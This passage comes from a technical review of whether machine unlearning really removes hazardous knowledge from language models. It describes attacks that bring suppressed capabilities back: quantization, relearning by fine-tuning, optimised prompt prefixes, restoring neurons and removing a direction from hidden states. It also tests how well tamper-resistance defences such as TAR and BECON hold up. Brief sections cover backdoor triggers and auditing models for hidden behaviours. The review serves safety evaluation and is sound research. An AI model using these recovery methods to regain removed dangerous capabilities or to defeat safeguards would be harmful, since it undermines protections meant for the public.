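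The saving experiment supports the same point with real models. NPO with retain training failed the 4-bit test when the weights were saved one way and passed when they were saved another way. The version that passed also had larger edits overall, so it may have removed somewhat more knowledge. But a storage setting is unlikely to determine whether a model loses its knowledge of the news, so both versions probably suppressed much of it, and only one did so in a form that rounding could undo.

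Yuan and Yuan found no large recovery on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, even with the faulty saving. An unlearned Zephyr-7B scored 34.0% before 4-bit rounding and 33.4% after. It is also unclear how much rounding would restore the scores of larger models. Unlearning had little effect on the largest model they tried, which has 27 billion weights, because of the frozen weights, so rounding had almost nothing to restore.

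## Fine-tuning: recovery or new learning?

Fine-tuning is a much stronger elicitation method than rounding or pruning, but it trains the model on new text, which may contain the knowledge the tester is looking for. A higher score afterward is evidence against removal only if the training brought back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, rather than teaching the model the material again.

In the formula $S = 0.25 + 0.75\,kr$, recovery raises $r$ and new learning raises $k$. The two unlearned models in the earlier example both scored 28%, but one had lost nearly all the answers and the other rarely expressed them. Fine-tuning both for long enough on a textbook that covers the whole exam may bring both to 70%, and the final score would not show which model had lost the answers. The Mistral-7B experiment by Li and colleagues has this weakness because they fine-tuned the model on the same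 hacking text they had used as the forget set. Lynch and colleagues' test has it too, because they used sentences from the Harry Potter books to raise a model's Familiarity score.

Some researchers measure how quickly fine-tuning restores the score, on the theory that a model recovers old knowledge faster than it learns new material. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that nobody knows how quickly a model that had lost the material would learn it again. A defence that only slows training also looks effective on this measure, even if the knowledge remains. Deeb and Roger proposed a test in which the training text does not contain the answers.

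### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 and the training text had said so. If unlearning fully removes the date, the final weights should look the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the weights after ordinary training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal then means that

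$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$, Shannon's mutual information, measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack.

To test whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them, researchers start with facts that the model knows and that do not help to predict one another. They make the model unlearn all of them, split them at random into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$, fine-tune the model on $T$, and measure its accuracy on $V$. If unlearning only hid the facts, it probably hid both sets in a similar way, so training the model to state the facts in $T$ may also make it state those in $V$. If unlearning removed the facts, the model can only guess the answers in $V$, because the facts in $T$ do not help to predict them.

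The test therefore fails if someone can work out facts in $V$ from facts in $T$. WMDP contains pairs of near-identical questions, such as two about what "grunts" are in the hacking tool Covenant. If one were in $T$ and the other in $V$, fine-tuning would teach the model the test answer, and the tester would wrongly conclude that unlearning had left it in the weights. Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP's 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions down to 785, dropping near-duplicates and questions that test a skill with a common template. They also ran the test on the years of major twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects grouped into categories with little overlap, and the birth years of invented people. Each test used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing.

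They mostly used Llama-3-8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set (often called gradient difference), and training on wrong answers. Their main results cover unlearned models whose accuracy on the retain set had fallen by at most 5%. They summarised each result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after fine-tuning on } T}.$$

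Both models get the same fine-tuning, so a general benefit such as practice with the question format raises both figures. For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

That figure is easy to misread because a model that knows nothing still has a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 70%, a model that guesses blindly and scores 25% has a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge still came back. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, fine-tuning brought back most of the forgotten years.

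The results were different for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach Llama by fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. The original model cannot score above 100%, so these unlearned models must have scored below 35% on the held-out birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same fine-tuning, probably a little above chance because this was the best of many runs. By this test, models unlearned with the two methods did hardly better on the birthdays than one that had never been trained on them.

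Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the original training does, and that this makes them easier to remove. If they are right, *TOFU* and other benchmarks built on invented facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is for hazardous knowledge, which models mostly learn in their original training.

An early version of the birthday experiment had a mistake that changed the conclusion. Some invented names appeared more than once, with different birth years, and fine-tuning seemed to recover the birthdays. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

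The test could also miss knowledge if each fact were hidden separately, because recovering one would not recover the others. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning while training only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. They also required the model to keep answering correctly about other invented people, which ruled out a blanket refusal to discuss birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 83%. They concede that a model might still pass the test if every fact were hidden in a different part of the network. The method also does not work for skills such as programming, which cannot be divided into independent facts.

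### Relearning from harmless text

Fine-tuning on unrelated text also keeps the answers out of the training data. Hu and colleagues (2025) call the resulting recovery benign relearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that a small, unrelated dataset was enough to make an unlearned model produce harmful knowledge it had supposedly forgotten. The paper also describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biosecurity questions before unlearning with RMU, 29.9% afterwards, and 62.4% after fine-tuning on just five samples from the retain set. The rise after fine-tuning amounts to more than 400 extra correct answers, which five samples of permitted text cannot have supplied.

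McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, compared several kinds of training text directly. They were mainly presenting a new unlearning method, K-FADE, which takes a few large steps in the direction

$$(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_F.$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_F$ is the direction that most quickly makes the forget set less probable, and $G$ measures how much each change in the weights would disturb the model's predictions on the retain set. Multiplying by the inverse of $G$ shrinks the changes that would disturb those predictions most, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. On Zephyr-7B, the standard test did not distinguish K-FADE from two older methods, with biosecurity scores of 30.1% for K-FADE, 30.4% for RMU and 29.8% for ELM.

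McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models briefly on ordinary Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers, or a small part of the forget set. Nearly all of the biosecurity performance returned, and they conclude that none of the methods resists fine-tuning. Recovery after training on the forget set could reflect new learning, but Wikipedia text was enough to restore the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. The K-FADE model recovered less with Wikipedia text, but it did recover with the biology papers. Those papers probably did not teach it the answers, because WMDP's creators used keywords to filter out topics related to the test questions, as Dang and colleagues explain. Dang and colleagues also say that their own unlearned models, from which pruning recovered so much, do not withstand relearning, and that their method may not truly erase anything.

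A tester who had tried only Wikipedia text would have overestimated how much K-FADE removed. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, found a more extreme case using Qwen3-4B and the invented authors from *TOFU*. They measured how much of the reference answer's wording appeared in the model's reply, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 92.2 on the forget set, and RMU lowered this to 14.6. Fine-tuning on general instructions then raised the score only to 20.9, but fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten questions raised the score on the rest to 89.1.

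The forget set had 40 questions about two authors, so a tenth of it is four questions. Their answers may hint at the others, but they cannot supply the wording of the other 36. Nearly all the knowledge was therefore still in the model, even though fine-tuning on unrelated instructions had not recovered it. Recovery from unrelated text is strong evidence that unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, but failure to recover it this way is little evidence that the knowledge was removed.

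Text can also be related in form rather than subject. Li, Tao and colleagues cite an experiment by Yoon and colleagues in which fine-tuning on similarly worded questions about other invented authors brought back names the model had stopped producing.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why recovery is so easy. A model's internal representations vary mostly along a few dominant directions that many texts share. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent changed the representations mainly along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified linear model, they derive the share of the change along direction $k$ that $T$ steps of relearning reverse:

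$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the representations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only about 3%. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training on other facts of the same kind. If harmless text uses the same dominant directions, though, the formula would also account for benign relearning.

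### The objection that these tests teach the answers

Feng and colleagues think many published recoveries prove much less than researchers have assumed. They argue that common tests can make unlearning look worse or better than it is, but they don't claim that unlearning works.

Their first experiment used 2,000 multiple-choice questions about *TOFU*'s 200 invented authors and Phi-1.5, a small model released before *TOFU* existed. They fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others, which they describe as being about different people. Facts about one invented person should reveal nothing about another, yet accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. The questions must therefore contain patterns that carry over between authors. GPT-4 invented these people and may, for example, have matched names to birthplaces in predictable ways. Practice with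 the question format may also have helped such a small model. A tester who fine-tunes an unlearned model on the remaining authors could mistake the same improvement for recovered knowledge.

Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about attacks that search for a revealing prompt. One such attack puts 100 optimised tokens in front of every question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the added text can carry up to

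$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

They estimate that storing the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, at 2 bits per answer. The added text could therefore hold enough answers to explain the attack's score of almost 55%. To show that this can happen, they trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biosecurity test until it overfitted, then used it to optimise a prefix. The prefix raised the score of the original model, which had not been trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

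This part of the objection is weaker than the experiment with invented authors. What the search could put into the prefix matters more than how much a prefix can hold. In the demonstration, the search ran on a model that had been trained on the whole test, whereas the attack on the real unlearned model used fewer than ten questions. A leak is still possible in that attack, because the search also compares the unlearned model's internal states with those of the original model, which still has the tested knowledge. But the demonstration doesn't establish that the prefix carried answers. The model already scored well above chance without that training, and the prefix may have helped it use knowledge it already had.

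The other main problem is the answer format. A tester can take the letter the model gives the highest probability, or compare the probabilities of the four answer texts. Fine-tuning largely restored the scores of unlearned models when Feng and colleagues compared letters, but not when they compared texts, especially for NPO. The optimised prefix produced a score of 53.9% by letters and 26.3% when the model had to write its own answer. They also searched for the shortest added text that makes a model give the right answer. For written answers, the search succeeded more often after NPO than before any unlearning, and less often after RMU. For letters, NPO and RMU looked similar.

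Under the proposed principle of minimal information injection, testers should put as little new information as possible into the model and declare how much they allowed, as a kind of budget. Under a second proposed principle, downstream task awareness, they should test the model in the various ways people will actually use it and report leakage separately for each format.

### Controls that separate the two explanations

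The experiment with Phi-1.5 also suggests the remedy. Phi-1.5 never knew the material, so its improvement measures how much the fine-tuning teaches. Call the accuracy after identical fine-tuning $A_u$ for the unlearned model, $A_n$ for a model that never knew the material, and $A_o$ for the original. The share of the knowledge that survived unlearning is then roughly

$$\frac{A_u - A_n}{A_o - A_n}.$$

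Suppose the fine-tuning text contains patterns that raise a model with no relevant knowledge from 25% to 40%. If the unlearned model rises from 28% to 62% and the original scores 70%, part of the 34-point rise may well be new learning. But the unlearned model still ends up 22 points above the model that never knew the material, compared with 30 points for the original, so the leaked patterns don't explain the whole recovery.

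Like the retrained model in *TOFU*, this control is easy to build for invented facts but hard to build for hazardous biology. Deeb and Roger had a comparison model only for the birthdays. For the other facts, they relied on choosing questions carefully, which does not rule out every shortcut. If the right year were never the earliest or the latest of the four options, for example, a model could learn this from $T$ and score 50% on $V$ without knowing any history.

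Later results from Xiao and colleagues, who ran the same test on versions of three of the same sets of facts, largely close the gap. After fine-tuning on $T$, their most resistant model scored 30.9% on the held-out years in $V$, whereas a model unlearned with RMU scored 64.3%. If $T$ had contained a way to work out the answers to $V$, the resistant model should have learned it too. Its general knowledge was nearly intact (63.8% on MMLU, against 65.1% for the original model), so it had not simply broken down. It might have become unusually hard to train on this subject, but the simpler explanation is that the years in $T$ reveal little about those in $V$, and that RMU had left most of the years in $V$ in the weights.

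When no comparison model exists, fine-tuning on text without the answers is another way to distinguish recovery from new learning. Feng and colleagues regard recovery from retain-set samples as stronger evidence than recovery from the forget set. This test works best when the text is short and far from the subject. The 8,000 Harry Potter sentences met neither condition, but Łucki and colleagues' five samples nearly met both.

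The objection about formats matters more for claims about danger than for claims about removal. A model cannot choose the right letter on hundreds of held-out questions unless something in it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so a recovered letter score is enough to refute removal, provided the controls are in place. It doesn't show that the model can write useful instructions, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Feng and colleagues also found that relearning took fewer samples when the training text matched the format of the unlearning text, so a relearning test that recovers nothing may just have used the wrong format.

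### Equal scores before relearning and unequal scores after

Once a relearning test has good controls, it can show directly whether the standard score predicts how much knowledge survives. Xiao and colleagues compared combinations of methods on Llama-3.1-8B. MLP Breaking changes part of each layer's output so that it no longer points in its original direction. CIR removes the common directions from each update to the weights. Their own addition, MCU, removes the dominant directions from the representations before computing the forget loss, which pushes unlearning into the minor directions that relearning reverses slowly. These are accuracies on held-out cybersecurity questions, in percent:

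| Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | not applicable |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MLP Breaking with MCU and the version that also includes CIR score 0.1 points apart on the standard test and 20.4 points apart after relearning. A developer who chose the model with the lowest standard score, 20.2%, over the one that scored 25.9% would get the model that recovers more after relearning.

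In one of the best results, the biosecurity score was 25.6% before relearning and 24.2% after, so the attack recovered nothing. The formula for recovery implies that minor directions also come back, given enough steps. But Xiao and colleagues argue separately that an attacker's training signal along these directions mostly averages out, so even unlimited steps would not rebuild them reliably. They name jailbreaks and rounding as threats that their main tests don't cover.

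Li, Tao and colleagues found even larger reversals. On *TOFU*'s questions about invented authors, with Qwen3-4B, RMU scored 14.6 on the plain test and NPO scored 19.0, so RMU appeared to have forgotten more. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten questions, the RMU model scored 89.1 and the NPO model 18.8. On a second benchmark, with multiple-choice questions about real people, every method they tested reduced the score on forgotten facts to zero. The same kind of fine-tuning then raised it to 41.8% for RMU, 26.0% for gradient difference and 8.9% for NPO.

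NPO's low scores after relearning are not clear evidence of removal either. On the questions about real people, 8.9% is lower than blind guessing would score with up to eleven options per question. On the invented authors, a model that never saw them should score well above 19, because ordinary replies share words with the reference answers. When McKinney and colleagues tested a different model, a version trained without the forgotten authors scored about 40 on a similar measure. The NPO models were probably still avoiding the right answers after relearning. NPO also damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep, reducing accuracy on the retained questions about real people from 81.1% to 55.0%.

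A low score after relearning can also mean that a model has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks plasticity and measured it by teaching each unlearned model something harmless, such as sorting news stories by topic. They trained their defence, UMU, by repeatedly simulating a relearning attack, penalising any return of the forgotten answers, and keeping the model close to a reference model on everything else. If the reference stays as it was before the simulated attack, the penalty also punishes ordinary learning. UMU therefore applies the same simulated update to the reference. These are results for Llama-3.2-3B after gradient difference, with both defences at their strongest setting:

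| Model | Forgotten wording after relearning (0 to 100) | Accuracy on news topics after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| Defence with a fixed reference | 9.7 | 74.4 |
| UMU | 11.3 | 84.6 |

The two defences look almost equally resistant to relearning. But the model with the fixed reference learned the news task 10 points less well, so part of its resistance may come from a general difficulty with learning. A relearning test needs a control like the news task, because a model that no longer responds to training will pass the test even if it still has the capability.

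### When a defence survives the attacks its inventors tried

Several recent defences are meant to withstand fine-tuning, which makes them especially relevant to open-weight models. Among the best known is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that the safeguard survives them. A developer can then fine-tune the finished model in various ways and report that the safeguard still holds.

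To conclude that it will hold in general, the developer must assume that a model which survives these fine-tuning runs would also survive others. This is the monotone-elicitation assumption again, with fine-tuning runs in place of test questions, and it is doubtful for the same reason. Just as unlearning methods train a model to score badly on the forget set, TAR trains it to do well against simulated attacks, so success against similar attacks may not carry over to different ones. Deeb and Roger point out that the TAR paper itself reports that the method fails when the attacker fine-tunes a small add-on instead of all the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is about the problem of testing such claims.

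Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text so that fine-tuning has less to build on. They searched a wider range of fine-tuning settings than they had used for ordinary unlearning methods. The best settings brought accuracy on held-out facts to the same level as fine-tuning the undefended model did.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, re-tested TAR and RepNoise alongside their own defence, BECON. They fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful instructions and measured the percentage of replies to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged as harmful:

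| Defence | Shortest run | Four times as long | Twenty times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 54.5 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 15.7 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 27.5 | 52.5 |

BECON looks almost immune after the shortest run, but RepNoise looks safer than BECON after a run four times as long, and all three fail at about the same rate after the longest. The strength of the training mattered as much as its length. As Nguyen and colleagues increased the strength, RepNoise's figure stayed at 13% or less for three settings, then jumped from 9.6% to 54.5% at the next. A developer who stopped before that last setting would have reported a robust defence. These figures measure willingness to give harmful replies rather than knowledge, so they are evidence about how long a safeguard lasts, not about whether a capability was removed.

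The theory behind BECON explains why it fails eventually. An older idea is to shape the model so that harmful training converges slowly. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, the distance between the current weights $\theta_t$ and the best ones $\theta^*$ obeys

$$\lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t} \lVert \theta_0 - \theta^* \rVert^2,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and the condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its gentlest. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the bound allows 37% of the squared distance to remain after 1,000 steps, but less than 1% after 5,000. A large $\kappa$ therefore buys time at best. It may not even do that, because the formula is only an upper limit and the real training may go faster. BECON also makes the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights, so that the first steps achieve little.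 Nguyen and colleagues say plainly that their method slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

They also tested BECON as an addition to unlearning. A Zephyr-7B model unlearned with NPO scored about 26% on WMDP's biosecurity questions and 63% after relearning on the largest amount of forget-set text they tried. With BECON, the score after the same relearning was 36%. The difference is large, but even the largest amount of relearning was modest, and BECON's protection against harmful instructions also looked excellent until the runs got longer. Since the relearning text came from the forget set, the scores don't show how much of either rise was recovery.

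It is easier to show that a defence works under a limited range of training settings. That can be enough when a company fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, because the customers supply the data but the company can choose how long and how hard to train. Nguyen and colleagues simulated this with customer data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. After fine-tuning, 3.7% of the replies to malicious prompts were harmful with the BECON defence, compared with 23.9% without a defence.

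McKinney and colleagues found a cheap way to reapply unlearning after each customer's training. They saved the difference between the unlearned and the original weights and added it to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

This step lowered the biosecurity scores again, even for models fine-tuned directly on the forget set, and it worked best with K-FADE. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the step.

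## Evidence from inside the model

Fine-tuning may teach a model the answers, and the comparison models that would rule this out rarely exist for real hazards. A tester who has the weights can instead examine the unlearned model's hidden states, which are each layer's internal representations of the tokens, as it reads a question. If the tester can work out the right answer from the hidden states, or get the model to produce it by changing a small part of the computation, the low score didn't mean that the knowledge was gone.

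### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts something from it. To look for hazardous knowledge, a tester records the hidden state $h$ at one layer for each multiple-choice question and fits a probe such as

$$p(j \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}{\sum_i e^{w_i \cdot h + b_i}},$$

where $j$ is one of the four letters, and the numbers $w_j$ and $b_j$ belong to the probe. The tester trains the probe on some of the questions, leaves the language model alone, and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. In terms of usable information, this widens the set of readers from people who see only the model's answers to people who see its hidden states.

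A probe may learn to answer the questions itself instead of reading out what the model knows. A hidden state in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on 1,000 questions can almost always fit any set of answers, including wrong ones. Its accuracy on the training questions is therefore not evidence of what the model knows. Accuracy on held-out questions is better evidence, but a probe can still rely on a shortcut. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, for example, a probe that learned to detect the longest option would beat chance without using any knowledge of biology.

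One check is a control task, in which the tester keeps the questions, replaces the right answers with labels unrelated to the subject (such as a random letter for each keyword), and trains an identical probe. If the new probe does nearly as well as the original, this kind of probe is powerful enough to learn a task by itself, and the original's success on the real answers proves little. The control task doesn't catch the length shortcut, which exists only for the real answers. Training the same kind of probe on a model that never knew the material catches both problems, and only the amount by which the original probe outscores that one counts as surviving knowledge.

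With these controls in place, a successful probe shows that the unlearned model still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones while it processes the question. Lynch and colleagues' results suggest that this happens, since their probes could read the answers to easy Harry Potter questions from the unlearned model as well as from the original.

A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because it measures only what the model computes about a particular text and so can't establish that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Li and colleagues trained probes on a model unlearned with RMU, and the probes did barely better than chance. Yet fine-tuning later recovered most of the knowledge from other RMU models. Both results can be true because RMU's scrambling leaves little for a probe to detect but may leave most of the weights that would have produced the answer unchanged.

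### Reading words from the middle layers

A second tool needs no training. A language model's last step multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token, and turns the result into probabilities. A tester can apply the same step to the hidden state $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell).$$

This gives the model's provisional ranking of possible next words at layer $\ell$. If the right answer ranks first at layer 20 of 32 but far down by the last layer, the model worked out the answer and then suppressed it. The tester has to compare the right option with the wrong ones, because all four appear in the question and any of them might rank highly in the middle layers just because the model has read it. Failure to find the answer proves little here too, because an earlier layer may represent it in a form that the final matrix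 can't decode.

Researchers can also interpret single neurons, each of which adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, multiplied by how active the neuron is. In July 2026, Anthropic released the J-lens, a tool that translates what a neuron adds into words the model might say. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the J-lens to describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

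### Changing a part and watching the answer

Neither tool shows that a particular part of the model causes the low score. To show that, a tester must change the part and see whether the right answers return.

In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied suppression in a model that certainly had the knowledge. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of their 129 two-option questions correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the fall to an interaction between internal features that detect harm and a feature associated with refusal, which kept the model from attending to the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature alone, a very small internal change, brought accuracy back to 93%, a recovery of $R \approx 0.87$ on the scale used for password-locked models.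 However, this suppression came from the prompt, and the result may not carry over to unlearning, which changes the weights.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons can be enough to control a behaviour, so it isn't surprising that small changes have large effects. But the neurons that control whether an answer appears are not necessarily the ones that store it.

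An intervention can also fail simply because it was badly chosen. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the text, in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Pushing the hidden states along a direction taken from a probe worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, so the null result reflected a poor choice of direction, although a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage these pushes do to a model's written answers, so a tester should also read some of the altered model's text.

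### Fourteen of 23 unlearned models

The largest attempt to apply these tools to unlearning is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program in November 2026. Shone and Dunlap examined public checkpoints that other researchers had unlearned on WMDP's cybersecurity material, to find out how each family of methods lowers accuracy and whether the facts remain. The detailed figures below come from a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

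Shone and Dunlap scored 23 checkpoints in two ways. The usual method takes the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gives the highest probability, and some checkpoints scored close to 25% on it. The other method drops the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. Scored this way, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

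Feng and colleagues had found the opposite pattern after relearning, when letters revealed more recovered knowledge than answer texts did. Neither format is reliably more sensitive, so a tester should use both.

"Most of the questions they had got right before" is a weaker standard than it sounds. Suppose the original model puts the right answer first on 46% of all questions. By the formula $S = 0.25 + 0.75\,kr$ with $r = 1$, it knows 28% of the answers and guesses another 18% correctly, so about 39% of its right answers are lucky guesses. Now suppose that unlearning removes every fact but leaves the model's preferences about wording alone, so that it repeats all those guesses. Among the questions it used to get right, it would still get

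$$0.39 + 0.61 \times 0.25 \approx 0.54,$$

or 54%. With completely fresh guesses, it would get 25%. A checkpoint that only just passes the halfway mark could therefore have lost the knowledge altogether. A model that had never seen the material would show where between 25% and 54% the true baseline lies. Without one, the count of 14 is good evidence only for checkpoints that score well above 54%.

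### Triggers and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap also found two main mechanisms that lowered the scores. In the first, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger. When the model reads such text, something disrupts its internal processing, and the answer never forms properly. This resembles the explanation suggested earlier for ELM, where a long passage of irrelevant text weakened the suppression. According to 新智元, the methods that looked successful on the standard letter test were the ones that worked this way. If so, the methods with the lowest scores in the comparison had the most effective triggers, and a developer who ranked methods by score would have been selecting for those triggers.

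In the second mechanism, the answer seems to form partway through the layers and then be overridden near the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR all worked this way. Their training raised the activation of a group of neurons that were already active on every kind of text, by 3 to 50 times for the first three methods and by several hundred times for TAR. Because neurons that are always active add nearly the same thing to every hidden state, strengthening them may push the model toward particular outputs whatever the question. A constant push toward the letter C, for example, would lower a four-option score to about 25% while hardly changing which answer text the model gives the highest probability. Such a push would also help explain why these methods so often damage a model's other abilities.

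In the same study, neuron readings helped to uncover hidden behaviours that the researchers already knew about. They gave a Claude Opus 5.5 auditor 58 small add-ons, each trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as knowing a secret word and never saying it. The auditor identified the behaviour in 40% of its attempts when it could see only outputs, in 61% when it could also amplify the largest change made by fine-tuning, and in 75% when it had neuron readings as well. Even with neuron readings, the auditor failed in a quarter of its attempts, so an audit of this kind that finds nothing can't establish that there is no hidden behaviour.

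### Restoring a few dozen neurons

Each checkpoint had about 460,000 neurons. In several checkpoints, Shone and Dunlap restored only a few dozen neurons, roughly one in ten thousand, to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed correct answers ranked first again.

One objection is that the researchers may have put back some of the knowledge that unlearning had destroyed, because a neuron restored to its original state carries its original weights or activity that depends on them. The number of weights doesn't rule this out. In a Llama model of this size, each neuron has about 12,000 weights, so 40 neurons have nearly half a million. The answers to all 1,987 cybersecurity questions would take only about 4,000 bits, at 2 bits each.

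A better reply draws on how models store facts. In their companion work, Shone and Dunlap tried to make a model get 18 facts wrong by changing neurons, and for 15 of them, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons. If unlearning had destroyed hundreds of facts spread across this many neurons, restoring a few dozen neurons should have repaired very little. More likely, those neurons had been blocking answers that the rest of the network could still produce.

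The reply isn't conclusive, because a model can recall one fact by several routes, so deleting a fact may require changing many more neurons than supplying it does. Two further experiments would help. The tester could choose which neurons to restore using one set of questions and then measure recovery on unrelated questions, as Deeb and Roger did with fine-tuning. Or the tester could set the same neurons to their average activity on ordinary text, which would stop them from blocking answers without restoring any information specific to the question.

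Part of the case for suppression also depends on the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A few dozen neurons may therefore not be enough to show whether a much larger model still has the knowledge.

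### Removing one direction

Shone and Dunlap's other intervention avoids most of this objection, because it takes something away. They found that unlearning shifts a model's hidden states on cybersecurity questions in one overall direction. If $d$ is that direction, with length 1, the standard way to remove it from a hidden state $h$ is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

This deletes the part of $h$ that lies along $d$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The operation is the same for every question, so it can't supply the information that the answer to one question is B and the answer to the next is D. If it restores many right answers, the information that distinguishes them must already have been in the rest of the hidden state.

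For models unlearned with K-FADE or CUT (the first version of RMU), removing this one direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. These shares presumably refer to questions that the models got right before unlearning, since models of this size get less than half of the whole benchmark right. Complete removal could also have produced the starting shares, so scoring by answer text would not by itself have shown that the knowledge survived. The shares after the intervention are well above 54%, which makes this the study's strongest evidence of surviving knowledge.

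CUT deliberately steers representations along a chosen direction, so the result is close to what one would expect. K-FADE's loss has no term that does this, but it still produced a shift that one subtraction could largely undo.

The choice of which direction to remove matters a great deal. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often do so through a single direction, so removing it can test whether an unlearned model is simply refusing to answer. In at least one model unlearned on biosecurity text with a variant of RMU, removing the refusal direction stopped the refusals but did not change the WMDP score. Removing the direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's representations of hazardous text recovered much of the lost accuracy. The first result shows only that refusal was not keeping the score down, though on its own it might have been mistaken for evidence that the capability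 had been removed.

Higher multiple-choice accuracy after direction removal doesn't show that the model can write usable instructions, just as it doesn't after relearning. Some unlearned models write incoherent text on any subject, and they may still do so after their score has risen.

### How scattered the representations are

All these interventions require a tester to find the right place to intervene. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measurement that involves no attack. For each question about a subject, they write a version without the identifying names, so that "Harry Potter" might become "the boy". They then subtract the hidden state of the anonymous version from that of the original:

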